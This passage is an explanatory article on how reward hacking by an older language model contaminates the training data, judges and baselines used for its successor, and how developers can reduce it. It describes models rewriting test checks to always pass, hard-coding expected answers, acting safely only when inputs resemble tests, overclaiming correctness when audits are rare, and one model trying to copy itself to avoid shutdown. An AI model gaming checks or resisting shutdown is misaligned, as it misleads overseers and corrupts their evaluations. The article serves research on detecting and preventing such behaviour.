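# How gaming by one AI model corrupts the baselines used to evaluate the next

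## What gaming is, and how an older model's output reaches a newer model's evaluation

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use older models to build and test newer ones. The older model may write practice examples for the newer one, supply the answer key for a test, grade the newer model's work, or set the score the newer model has to beat. The practice is cheap and now common. For example, the Qwen Team used its Qwen2.5 models to write trillions of tokens (word fragments) of training text for Qwen3, then reported Qwen3's gains over Qwen2.5 (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025).

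If an older model (the *predecessor*) earned part of its good results through shortcuts that nobody noticed, a newer model (the *successor*) can learn those shortcuts from its training data. The resulting errors can also get into the tests that the successor takes. The two models may come from the same company or from different ones.

### A broken program that passes its test

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, to repair a function that should recognise prime numbers. An automatic test runs the function on a few numbers and passes if every answer is right. The agent cannot find the bug, so it replaces the check in the test file with a line that always returns "True". The test now passes and the scoring program records a success, though the function is still broken. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues found in *Countdown-Code* (2026) that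 OpenAI's o4-mini occasionally did much the same on arithmetic puzzles it had failed to solve.

*Gaming*, which most of the literature calls reward hacking, is when a model gets a high score without accomplishing the task the score is meant to measure. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, traces gaming to gaps in automated scoring. For example, an evaluator wants an agent to fix a bug, but the scoring program checks only whether the code passes the tests, and an agent can sometimes pass them without fixing the bug.

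Rewriting the tests is the crudest way to game an evaluation, and evaluators can block it by restoring the original test files before grading. CAISI searched its logs from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software, for cheating. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* reports that every attempt to edit the tests failed because the scoring system restores them. But o4-mini passed 5 of 498 tasks by cheating in other ways, such as disabling a check inside the program it was supposed to repair.

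*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures this tendency by altering tests to contradict the written instructions, so that an honest solution must fail. In the simplest example, the test requires that 7 not be prime, and the model passes by adding a line that returns "False" for 7 alone. The rate of gaming depends heavily on the setting as well as on the model. GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, passed 76 per cent of one impossible set made from SWE-bench and 2.9 per cent of another made from short programming puzzles.

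The *proxy score* is the score the pipeline computes, and the *true score* is the one a correct check of the task would give. Khalifa and colleagues could define both exactly because a model solves their puzzles by combining given numbers into a target. The proxy score is 1 if the test file returns "True", and the true score is 1 if the expression equals the target and uses each number once. Gaming is a proxy score of 1 with a true score of 0. The true score is easy to compute for arithmetic, but for a repair to a large program, somebody may have to read the code, so developers rely on the proxy.

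*Inflation* is the proxy score minus the true score. If an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks and a careful reviewer finds that it solved 70, inflation is ten points. Inflation is a net figure, because automatic checks also reject correct work. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a rule-based mathematics checker that rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. If an agent games six tasks and the checker rejects six of its correct solutions, inflation is zero, so low inflation does not rule out gaming.

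### How one model's output trains another

A model starts as a *base model*, trained on a huge body of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further. In *supervised fine-tuning*, they adjust it to imitate example outputs for given inputs, so it also picks up any bad habits in the examples. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts each task several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely.

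*Distillation* trains one model, the *student*, on the output of another, the *teacher*. The student may learn from the teacher's finished answers or from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes small students that first learn from answers that teachers wrote, then write their own answers, which are used for further fine-tuning. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained specialist models by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then used distillation in place of the mixed reinforcement learning stage it had used to train its previous model.

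Many tasks, such as writing legal advice, produce output that a program cannot check. For these tasks, developers use a *judge*, a language model that scores an output or picks the better of two. In pairwise tests, they often compare every model's outputs with those of one fixed model, the *anchor*.

### One development cycle, four ways in

Suppose a company's current coding model learned during training to edit tests when it got stuck. Its scores were good, and nobody looked further. The company is now building a successor.

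To get training examples for the successor, engineers run the predecessor on thousands of coding tasks and keep the runs whose final result passes the automatic check (*outcome filtering*). They then fine-tune the new base model on those runs. The filter discards runs that failed without gaming but keeps runs that passed by editing the test. The share of training examples that contain gaming is the *contamination ratio*. This route changes the successor but not the test used to evaluate it.

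The older model can easily be another company's. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a family of open models, names DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 as the main models its developers used to invent and carry out fine-tuning tasks. In one phase of training, the developers used all the resulting runs without filtering for correctness. They did later audit the finished flagship model's passing runs on a benchmark to see whether it had solved the tasks or gamed them.

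The company also needs *labels and reference answers*. A label is a tag on an example, such as "correct" or "harmful", and a reference answer is the stored answer against which a program marks a model's answer. Where no human has written these, the predecessor does. An error in the training data teaches the successor the wrong answer, while an error in a test lowers the score of a successor that answers correctly and raises the score of one that repeats the predecessor's mistake. If the company draws its training and test questions from the same stock, the errors affect both the successor and its measurement. The same problem arises with automatic tests for code. Gupta and Joshi report an audit in which a language model wrote new tests to repair weak ones; 61.9 per cent of the time, the new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

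The predecessor's *judgments* can also affect the successor's evaluation. During training, they determine which examples are kept or which attempts earn a reward, and so change the successor itself, while in the final test they change the measurement. A single model often fills several of these roles at once. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to write the reasoning and answers for the fine-tuning data, and then to rate the responses for accuracy, fluency and other qualities to decide which to keep.

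In *Autodata* (2026), researchers trained a small model using rewards from a judge built on the model Kimi-K2.6, and Kimi also graded the trained model's answers to legal questions. The researchers recognized the risk and had GPT-5 grade the same answers. The model trained on their new kind of data beat the comparison model under both judges, by 0.393 to 0.343 with Kimi and by 0.441 to 0.377 with GPT-5. This is decent evidence that the higher score doesn't come from a quirk peculiar to Kimi, but weaker evidence that it doesn't come from errors both judges share. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges share so many errors that together they provide only about as much information as two independent judges.

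The last route is through the *score to beat*, because the company runs both models on the same benchmark and announces the difference. This route affects only the measurement, not the successor itself. DeepSeek-V4's developers, for example, compared their new base models with the older V3.2 under identical settings, though mostly on question-and-answer tests, which offer little room for gaming. Identical settings make a comparison fairer, but they don't remove inflation from the older score. On a benchmark with loopholes, a successor that doesn't exploit them has to beat a score that its predecessor partly gamed. NIST's *Background* says of comparisons in general that loopholes in effect penalise models that keep closer to the intent of the instructions.

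### Why gaming differs from error and from sabotage

Every automatic check makes mistakes, and the important question for training is whether a model can learn to cause them. Gupta and Joshi take the terms "random" and "systematic" error from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026). A random error occurs at a fixed rate, whatever the question and the wording of the answer, while a systematic error depends on some feature of the answer, such as a keyword.

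Egashira and colleagues planted both kinds of error in a checker for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and trained small models against it. Random errors mostly slowed the learning. Then they made the checker accept any answer that contained "Certainly". The model learned to open with the word, and its accuracy stalled at 64.3 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent with a correct checker. When the keyword was "python", the model learned to write imitation program code followed by an arbitrary number, and accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent. The model did not exploit a keyword that worked only half the time. The setting is artificial, with planted errors and a single kind of sum, and Gupta and Joshi add that random errors also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed. But the arithmetic of training explains why the two kinds of error have different effects.

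A common method of reinforcement learning scores a group of attempts at the same task, subtracts the group's average from each score, and divides by the standard deviation:

weight = (score − group average) / standard deviation

Suppose that none of eight attempts fixes the bug, but one edits the test so that it passes. That attempt scores 1 and the others score 0, for an average of 0.125. The gamed attempt gets a weight of about +2.6 and each honest failure about −0.4. Training therefore pushes the model towards editing tests as hard as it would have pushed it towards a real fix. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) makes the same point about reward hacking generally. Random errors by the checker give pushes of the same size, but they favour different behaviours and largely cancel out over many tasks, whereas test editing is reinforced every time it works.

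A checker can also be consistently wrong without any model exploiting it. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which leaky programming tests raised the training score by 8.37 points while accuracy on separate, stricter tests barely changed. The leaks inflated the score, but the model had not learned to seek them out.

Sabotage is different again, because a saboteur intends to damage the successor or its test, and none of the four routes requires that intent. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, recalls that early systems found their high-scoring tricks more or less by accident, like the boat in a racing game that went round in circles collecting bonuses. Rogero also describes a case at OpenAI, which had built a scoring model to encourage a "nerdy" personality. The scoring model happened to favour answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and the chatbots in training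 took up the habit. OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on their outputs, and the mentions of goblins spread although nobody had wanted them.

Rogero documents that some recent models write in their reasoning that they intend to fool a test. Planning to pass a current test this way does not mean planning to distort the evaluation of a later model. NIST argues that a solution that defeats the evaluator's purpose makes the measurement invalid, whatever the model intended, understood or should have understood.

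### When the successor and the test share a shortcut

The routes do the most harm together. Suppose a successor solves 70 of 100 tasks honestly and tries to pass ten more by editing the tests. If the grading program restores the test files, the successor scores 70 and the logs record its failed edits. If the loophole is open but the successor never learned to use it, it also scores 70. It scores 80 only if it has learned the shortcut and the grading program rewards it. A rival version that solves 75 tasks honestly then loses the comparison, and the company keeps the worse model and the training recipe that produced it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that this wastes research effort on methods that win for reasons unrelated to the ability being measured.

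An evaluation is more likely to miss a newer model's bad habit if the same older model wrote the newer model's training examples and also wrote the answer key or grades the answers. The same flaw in the older model may then affect both the newer model's behavior and the evaluation used to test it.

More testing of the same kind will not expose gaming. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses reinforcement learning with a fixed, imperfect checker and derives the conditions under which the reward rises while correctness falls. It also shows that the information available during such training is in general too little to detect the wrong answers that the checker accepts. Its remedy is to add outside knowledge by auditing whether particular answers are correct. The proof concerns training, but the same problem affects a final test that relies on the same check, because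 the evaluator sees the same passes and failures that the training program saw. Someone has to read a sample of the answers, or mark them by a method that the predecessor had no part in.

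## Cheating examples in the training data

An older model gets many tasks wrong, so developers usually filter its output before training a newer model on it. Khalifa and colleagues call this outcome filtering common practice. The filter selects outputs by their proxy score, so it cannot remove gaming that succeeded in raising that score.

### How filtering concentrates the cheats

Suppose the older model solves a share *s* of its attempts honestly and passes a further share *c* by gaming. The rest fail, and the filter discards them. Among the examples that remain,

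contamination ratio = c / (s + c)

If the model solves 60 per cent of its attempts honestly and games 2 per cent, then 620 of every 1,000 attempts pass, and 20 of those, or 3.2 per cent, are cheats. On hard tasks, the same model might solve only 5 per cent honestly and game another 5 per cent. Then 100 of every 1,000 attempts pass and 50 of those are cheats, so the filter raises the share of cheats from 5 per cent to 50 per cent.

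Even with the same older model, the share of cheats in the training data therefore depends heavily on the mixture of tasks. If engineers run equal numbers of these easy and hard attempts and pool whatever passes, cheats make up 9.7 per cent of the pool. If they instead rerun the hard tasks until they have as many hard examples as easy ones, the figure rises to about 27 per cent.

Tests that reject correct work have a similar effect, because they lower *s*. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks taken from open-source software, and found that 55 per cent of the tasks judged had a test that rejects correct fixes. If such tests rejected half the honest solutions in the easy case above, the contamination ratio would roughly double, from 3.2 to 6.3 per cent.

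The formula treats every cheat as a success, but real attempts at gaming often fail. What the filter does to a particular shortcut depends on how often runs that use it pass, compared with runs in general:

share after filtering = share before × (pass rate of runs with the shortcut / overall pass rate)

The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) gives the figures needed to work this out for real coding runs. The team counted several kinds of suspicious behaviour in a Qwen-Turbo model's runs on its training tasks. The pass rate for these runs was 59.99 per cent.

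| Behaviour in the run | Share of all runs | Pass rate of those runs | Resulting share of passing runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.32% | 72.34% | 5.2% |
| Looking up the fix elsewhere | 7.03% | 61.69% | 7.2% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% | 25.8% |
| Tampering with the tests | 3.69% | 47.29% | 2.9% |
| Tampering with the grading program | 8.25% | 41.47% | 5.7% |

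Keeping only the runs that passed would lower the share that tampered with tests or the grading program, though mostly by a modest amount, and raise the share that found and copied the solution. These are associations, and a run may look at a leaked solution and still pass on its own merits, so the last column overstates the share of passes that gaming produced. The team had also closed some loopholes beforehand, for instance by deleting later entries from the project histories and cutting network access where a task did not need it.

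### From about 187 cheats to a model that cheats nearly every time

Khalifa and colleagues ran the clearest experiment on what such examples do to a student, using arithmetic puzzles. The model receives two files. One contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and the other contains the function that checks the answer. The model must return both files, so it can fill in the blank, change the numbers or the target to make the puzzle easier, or rewrite the check. The researchers used the true score only for monitoring, never as a reward.

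They collected about 16,000 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed. About 1.2 per cent of these, or some 187, were cheats that nobody had asked for. The share is low because o4-mini is good at these puzzles, which makes this close to the easy case above. But it seems to have cheated fairly often when it was stuck. If the failed solutions were all for puzzles it could not solve, it cheated on roughly a third of the puzzles it had no honest answer to.

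The researchers first trained eight open Qwen and Llama models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning on 4,000 puzzles, with no fine-tuning beforehand. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to game the proxy. The other six got better at arithmetic or at least didn't game the proxy.

Then they fine-tuned the resistant models on o4-mini's filtered solutions and repeated the reinforcement learning. The models still cheated at a rate near zero when the reinforcement learning began. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80 to 90 per cent during training and exceeded 96 per cent in the final evaluation. Part of that gap comes from how the next token was selected. Qwen2.5-7B cheated 96.3 per cent of the time when it always used the most likely token and 85.0 per cent when it sampled more freely. Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout, and Llama3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B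 stayed below 20 per cent.

In the two worst cases, the true score fell as the proxy score rose, so the models were no longer doing arithmetic they could do. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B had to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. It wrote that an exhaustive search had found nothing, although 83 − 96/6 − 10 is a solution. It then replaced the check with a line that returns "True" and left the answer blank.

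To test whether the 187 cheats caused the gaming or whether any fine-tuning on o4-mini's solutions would have, the researchers removed the cheats, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the remaining solutions and ran the same reinforcement learning. Gaming stayed near zero and the true score rose to about 0.78, the best result of any version they tried. For this model, then, about one example in eighty caused the gaming. Whether a model can also pick up the habit from examples that show no gaming is a separate question.

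### Why so few examples are enough

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already produces now and then. A model that never rewrites the test, for example, never gets rewarded for it. Fine-tuning on a few examples of cheating makes the model cheat occasionally, and rewarding that cheating during reinforcement learning makes it more frequent.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, put a number on this. They define the *exposure* of a shortcut as the count of rewarded uses to expect in each training step:

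exposure = attempts per step × how often the model produces the shortcut × how often the checker accepts it

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems, with a language model judging the answers. Some judges accept nonsense such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. Before any special training, only 19 of 174,760 responses fell into any of the 14 kinds of nonsense the researchers tracked. At 256 attempts per step, the model would be rewarded for nonsense less than once every thirty steps, even if the judge accepted every instance. A model that used a shortcut in 1 per cent of its attempts would be rewarded for it more than twice per step if the judge always accepted it.

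The researchers planted the nonsense answers in the fine-tuning data, each at 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 per cent of the examples. In the 12 main runs where gaming took off, the shortcut that took off first was always the one planted most often. The model gamed the judge in none of the three control runs without planted examples, but in all three matching runs with them. Together the planted answers made up about a quarter of the data, far more than o4-mini's 1.2 per cent, so Lyu and colleagues also ran a version with just two shortcuts, at 3 to 3.8 per cent in total. The model gamed the judge in all six runs of that version.

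The researchers compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the pool of problems. The model gamed the judge on the hard pool in seven pairs and on the easy pool in none. An accepted cheat gets more weight in training when the other attempts in its group fail, and on hard problems it carried about 2.6 times the weight it had on easy ones. The two pools also came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not fully explain the result. If difficulty is the main cause, hard tasks do damage twice, because the filter leaves more cheats among their examples and later training rewards those cheats more strongly.

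Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) reran the puzzle experiment in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, fine-tuning Qwen3-8B with the original code and data. Qwen3-8B then cheated on 4.7 per cent of puzzles, about four times the share of cheats in the data. A plausible reason is that the examples teach the student to cheat when stuck, and a weaker model gets stuck more often than o4-mini did. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model cheated on most puzzles.

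*Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same puzzles with Qwen2.5-3B and a set of o4-mini solutions, 10 per cent of which were cheats. The model rarely cheated after fine-tuning but did so more than 96 per cent of the time after reinforcement learning. A developer who tested for gaming between the two stages could easily have judged this model and the earlier ones safe.

### How the dose matters

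Some small models had not learned to cheat from the 1.2 per cent mixture. To test whether it contained too few cheats, Khalifa and colleagues built sets of 2,000 examples, replacing honest solutions with cheats until cheats made up 5, 10 or 20 per cent of each set. They then used these sets to put three models of about 3 billion parameters through the same training.

Gaming started earlier when the training data contained more cheating examples. Llama3.2-3B ended at about 80 per cent regardless of how many there were. With the fewest examples, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19 per cent and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40 per cent. Both reached between 45 and 52 per cent with more examples.

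The proportion of cheats seems to matter more than the number, so adding honest examples should help. Llama3.2-3B stayed below 20 per cent with about 187 cheats among 15,599 examples, but reached about 80 per cent with 100 among 2,000. Earlier research on deliberate data poisoning found that a fixed number of bad samples is enough to poison a model whatever the size of the dataset, and Khalifa and colleagues point out that their small models behave differently.

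The test has no training set with zero cheats, which makes the result for Qwen2.5-3B hard to interpret. That model's gaming rate was about 60 per cent in the earlier experiment, without fine-tuning, and was lower after fine-tuning at all three proportions of cheats. Perhaps the honest solutions, which made up at least 80 per cent of each set, taught it enough arithmetic to need the shortcut less. The result also depends on the set-up. With 10 per cent cheats, this model's gaming rate reached roughly 50 per cent in one laboratory's experiment and more than 96 per cent in *Right in the Right Way*, so no single contamination ratio can serve as a safe limit.

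Lyu and colleagues found a similar trend on their own problems. In their core runs, none of the 112 shortcuts planted at 0.3 per cent took off, compared with two of 112 at 1.2 per cent and seven of 112 at 4.0 per cent. The trend narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

### A particular trick or a general habit

A student could learn one trick from the examples, or it could learn to look for tricks. The second would be much harder to test for, because an evaluator would not know which trick to expect.

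The students copied much of their behaviour on the puzzles from o4-mini. When the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B cheated, it rewrote the check in more than 99.9 per cent of cases, as o4-mini had. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, never changed the check and instead changed the target to a number it could reach, for example from 57 to 175. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the demonstrations taught a specific way to cheat. That is likely, but the two models differ in size, which may account for some of the difference.

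They then gave the trained models ordinary programming problems from two public collections, HumanEval and LeetCodeDataset. The models could see up to three tests for each problem, and the rest were hidden. Another language model read the solutions that passed the visible tests and picked out those that just copied in the expected answers. One trained model had to write a function that finds the largest proper divisor of a number. The visible tests used 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1, so the model wrote a function that always returns 1.

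On HumanEval, the share of passing solutions that involved cheating rose from 3 per cent to 38 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 4 per cent to 41 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Qwen3-8B was still at 3 per cent after fine-tuning and reached 17 after reinforcement learning. Rates on the harder LeetCode problems ended between 10 and 14 per cent. The model that sorted the solutions agreed with human readers reasonably well but not perfectly, so the increases are more reliable than the exact levels.

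The puzzles had taught the models to rewrite checks, but on the new problems they copied answers instead. Khalifa and colleagues therefore argue that the models had picked up a disposition to exploit the proxy score. However, the new problems had nearly the same format as the puzzles, with two files to return and almost the same instructions. Ward and colleagues changed the format in five ways and tested a Qwen3-8B model that had learned to cheat on the puzzles. In one version, where the model could read the tests but not edit them, it copied in answers on 40.6 per cent of LeetCode problems, against 12.3 per cent for the model before reinforcement learning. In the other four, its rate of gaming was within about two percentage points of the earlier model's. In these experiments, then, gaming did spread to new ways of cheating, but it rarely continued when the format changed substantially.

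A study by IBM Research and the Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab looked beyond code. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, describes four tasks with built-in loopholes. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* explains what models did with them:

- In one task, harmful and harmless requests came in different writing styles. Models learned to behave safely when the style resembled a test and unsafely when it resembled ordinary use.
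- In another, models answered questions and reported whether their own answers were right. When audits were rare, they claimed to be right every time.
- A summarising task rewarded overlap in wording, and models produced summaries that scored well and were less useful to read.
- The last task asked for code inside a data record that also contained a score field. Models filled in the score.

The researchers then fine-tuned students on the output of a teacher that had become good at exploiting these loopholes, and the students also cheated more. This supports the puzzle result because the teacher had learned its gaming from rewards, as a real predecessor would, and the tasks were not all code. However, the experiment covered only a single step from teacher to student, and the loopholes were planted.

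The two accounts differ in tone about how far the gaming spreads. IBM Research describes the exploits as behaving like general skills, while the paper's abstract describes the transfer as "structured but limited". The abstract's description fits better with what happened when others changed the format of the puzzles. According to the abstract, gaming learned through reinforcement learning also persisted more in several cases than gaming copied from a teacher. This is only partly reassuring, because many student models later go through reinforcement learning themselves, where a copied trick can earn rewards.

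Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) found the broadest generalisation, in *School of Reward Hacks*. They had GPT-4o write 1,073 short dialogues covering 35 everyday tasks, such as writing a poem, an email or a simple function. In each, the user explains how they will grade the answer, for example by counting polite phrases, and the assistant gives a poor answer that scores well. They removed dialogues in which the assistant lied or did harm, then fine-tuned four models on the rest.

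The models also gamed new kinds of grading. They preferred graders who knew less, and when asked to write a function to score themselves, they wrote one that gave top marks. One model played chess on a computer where it could alter the game's files, and it tried to cheat in 94 per cent of games without any prompting, though not skilfully. Models told to cheat succeeded 27 per cent of the time before the training and 8 per cent after it. A comparison model trained on honest dialogues declined by a similar amount, so the short, single-answer format of the training probably caused the drop.

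GPT-4.1 also changed in ways unrelated to grading, for example by trying to copy itself to avoid being shut down. This happened when Taylor and colleagues trained it on the full variety of tasks, including the badly written poems, but not when they trained it only on the coding examples. A predecessor that games only its unit tests may therefore pass on a narrower range of bad behavior to the next model than one that games many kinds of grading.

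The dialogues differ from cheats that leak into training data in a real pipeline, because the researchers wrote them to show gaming and the user announces the grading rule in each one. The effects persisted when the researchers mixed in large numbers of ordinary dialogues, which makes the result more relevant to filtered data, where most examples are honest. However, the models had no reinforcement learning afterwards, and the tasks were simple.

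### Models that resist

Llama3.1-8B was trained on the same 187 cheating examples as the other student models but did not cheat during reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in earlier training may explain this, but they did not test the idea.

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, reports an even sharper difference between model families. EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole and fine-tuned models on 371 examples of gaming that covered 13 of the kinds. On the 13 unseen kinds, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B exploited about 25 per cent without being asked, while Alibaba's Qwen3 32B exploited under 5 per cent. Both found about 35 per cent when told to look for loopholes, so Qwen3 was able to find them but mostly did not exploit them unless asked.

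Yet Qwen3-8B cheated on nearly every arithmetic puzzle, most likely because every puzzle had the same loophole and the examples showed exactly how to use it. EleutherAI's problems required the model to work out an unfamiliar weakness each time. When the laboratory trained smaller Qwen3 models using reinforcement learning without fine-tuning, the models learned to game very slowly, if at all. A predecessor's cheats are probably most dangerous when the successor faces the same grading program, which is the normal situation inside one company.

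The effect of model size is the larger unknown. Most of the experiments that trained a student model on contaminated examples and then tracked it through reinforcement learning used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and leading models are far bigger. A bigger model solves more tasks honestly, so it has less need for shortcuts, but it is also better at finding them. The loopholes were also simple enough that the model could complete the cheat in a single reply and a reader would spot it at once. These studies therefore provide little evidence about gaming that a model spreads over a long session or disguises as ordinary work.

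### Removing the cheats, and what it costs

Deleting the cheating examples before fine-tuning was the simplest remedy in the puzzle experiment, and it worked best. Someone has to establish the true score of every training example, but only once. That takes a few lines of code for arithmetic, but for repairs to large programs it may require people or other models to read each run.

Khalifa and colleagues also tried three ways to limit the damage after fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on the contaminated set. All of them brought gaming below 20 per cent, at different prices:

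- *Instructions not to cheat.* These worked fast but wrecked the arithmetic. With a strict warning the true score fell to zero, and with a milder one it settled near 40 per cent.
- *Inoculation prompting.* During training, the instructions tell the model about the loophole and how to use it, and afterwards the developers delete that passage. The model cheated almost every time in training and hardly ever once the passage was gone. Its true score dropped early on and recovered only in part.
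- *Penalties.* The researchers deducted up to three quarters of the reward for each cheat they detected. The true score kept improving, and the largest penalty also cut cheating on HumanEval from 38 per cent to 15.

Penalizing cheating requires a detector that runs throughout training. This was easy for the puzzles, because a model can only cheat by altering a file, and a program can detect that by comparing files. In real software, the model is supposed to alter files, so a change alone doesn't show cheating. A detector that misses some kinds of gaming can also make the problem worse. In experiments by Ward and colleagues, penalizing the kinds a detector caught led models to adopt kinds it missed.

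The Qwen Team screens out real coding tasks whose instructions and tests do not match, and it monitors the steps of each run for behaviour such as fetching the published fix. *The Verification Horizon* reports that, across three versions of the SWE-bench benchmark, these measures cut the rate of tasks passed by gaming from 28.57 per cent to 0.56 per cent, while the rate of tasks solved cleanly rose from 40.22 to 60.53 per cent. The team applied the measures during reinforcement learning, but the same monitoring could screen a predecessor's runs before a successor trains on them.

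Such a screen has to catch most of the cheats to help much. Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on runs that leading models had produced on long coding tasks, half of them gamed. When the researchers removed every gamed run, the fine-tuned model cheated on fewer than about 5 per cent of 99 new tasks. It cheated more often when they removed none or only a fifth of the gamed runs. They trained each version once, so the exact rates are uncertain, but removing a fifth did so little because the remaining gamed runs still made up 44 per cent of the training data.

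## What passes from teacher to student when no cheating is visible

Deleting the cheating examples was enough to prevent gaming in the puzzle experiment. But the teacher there was another company's model, and nobody had encouraged it to cheat. Deletion may not be enough when a company trains a new model on the output of its own previous one. Several experiments have found that a student can take on a teacher's tendencies from examples that contain no visible trace of them. It can learn them from the teacher's reasoning about tests, from statistical patterns in text on unrelated subjects, or from the teacher's ordinary mistakes.

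### Honest answers with suspicious reasoning

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tried to produce a model that games its tests by training it only on examples with honest final answers. They gave GPT-4o-mini short programming problems, each with a set of tests, one of which was wrong. For example, one test for a function that finds the smallest of three numbers expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. A model can pass all the tests only by writing an exception for the faulty case.

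The researchers prepared and used the data in three steps:

1. They added an instruction telling the model to pass the tests even if it had to write such exceptions, because otherwise it would get no reward. With this instruction, 28 per cent of its solutions were hacks.
2. They drew ten attempts at each problem, kept honest ones, and removed any remaining hacks with a language model as judge. A search by hand caught two or three more that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples.
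3. They trained GPT-4o-mini on these examples with the instruction deleted, so that the honest solutions appeared to answer a neutral request.

After training, the model hacked new problems of the same kind significantly more often. When the researchers left the instruction in place during training, the same kind of honest data made the model hack less.

They also report that the honest examples without the instruction produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on nothing but hacks. One reader fairly objected that this comparison is misleading. The ordinary training still included the instruction to hack, which may have worked like inoculation prompting and made the all-hack training look milder than it is.

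The effect most likely comes from the reasoning that the model wrote before each answer. A judge found that the model mentioned the tests in 50 per cent of the reasoning texts, stated an intention to pass them in 32 per cent, and noticed that one was wrong in 20 per cent. In the smallest-number example, the model considered building a workaround for the faulty test, then wrote the correct function. A filter that checks only the answer keeps this example, and the student then learns to consider workarounds when nobody has mentioned them.

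Azarbal and colleagues also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest examples. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked at high rates before this training. A plausible explanation is that a model that seldom hacks learns mainly from the examples' discussion of workarounds, while one that often hacks learns mainly from the honest endings. In every model, though, training without the instruction led to more hacking than training with it.

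Researchers disagree about how much of this comes from the reasoning. Azarbal and colleagues argue that patterns specific to GPT-4o-mini can't be the whole cause, because the effect also appeared in other models, though such patterns may have added to it in GPT-4o-mini. Another suggestion was that filtering favours problems that are hard to hack, where the closest a model can get to hacking is to talk about it. Drawing ten attempts per problem should have weakened that bias, because ten attempts often include an honest solution even to a problem that invites hacking. The cleanest test would be to train on the answers with the reasoning deleted. Azarbal and colleagues agreed that this would be valuable but did not include it in the original experiment.

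The researchers doubt that this mechanism explains gaming by today's leading models. It could still matter when one model writes training examples for the next, because engineers often give the first model special instructions and then leave them out when they train the second. An earlier model that has learned to think about graders would probably write similar reasoning without being instructed to. The experiment did not test that case, but it gives developers a reason to screen the reasoning in training examples as well as the results.

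### Reversing the instructions

Developers can also reduce gaming by reversing the same contrast between instructions. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, describes the method. The model first writes answers under an instruction that discourages gaming. Developers then train it on those answers as though it had written them under an instruction that permits gaming, so the model practises behaving well even when the instruction allows otherwise. Unlike inoculation prompting, which changes only the instruction used in training, recontextualization also changes the instruction under which the model writes its answers.

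In one experiment, GPT-4.1-mini solved programming problems whose first test was always wrong. Researchers scored each attempt by the number of tests it passed, including the wrong one, and fine-tuned the model on its highest-scoring attempts. Using neutral instructions both to generate the attempts and to train on them led the model to write more hacks. The best results came from telling the model to write general solutions, then replacing that instruction with one to do anything to pass when training it on those solutions.

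Another experiment used the dialogues from *School of Reward Hacks*, in which the user says how the answer will be graded. Using the same instruction for both stages increased gaming, even when the instruction discouraged it. Only a more permissive instruction in training helped. A general invitation to overfit to the grading worked better than a description of the particular cheat, so developers may not need to know in advance which shortcut their scoring rewards. The method also made models less likely to overwrite the function that evaluates them or to flatter users.

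Recontextualization made some models slightly worse at following instructions, unsurprisingly, since their training paired requests with answers that did not fulfil them. The method also offers little when the scoring is already good. In an experiment on deception, a lie detector that caught 95 per cent of lies helped set the reward. Ordinary training reduced the rate of deception from 11.2 to 4.4 per cent, while recontextualization reduced it to 6.0. With a weaker detector, recontextualization did better than ordinary training, but the researchers later found that random instructions worked about as well, because of a side effect of the training algorithm. The coding and grading results are therefore better evidence for the method.

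A company can use the whole method only if it controls the instructions given to the predecessor when it writes. If it buys or downloads another model's finished output, it can change only the instructions used in training.

### Traits carried by strings of numbers

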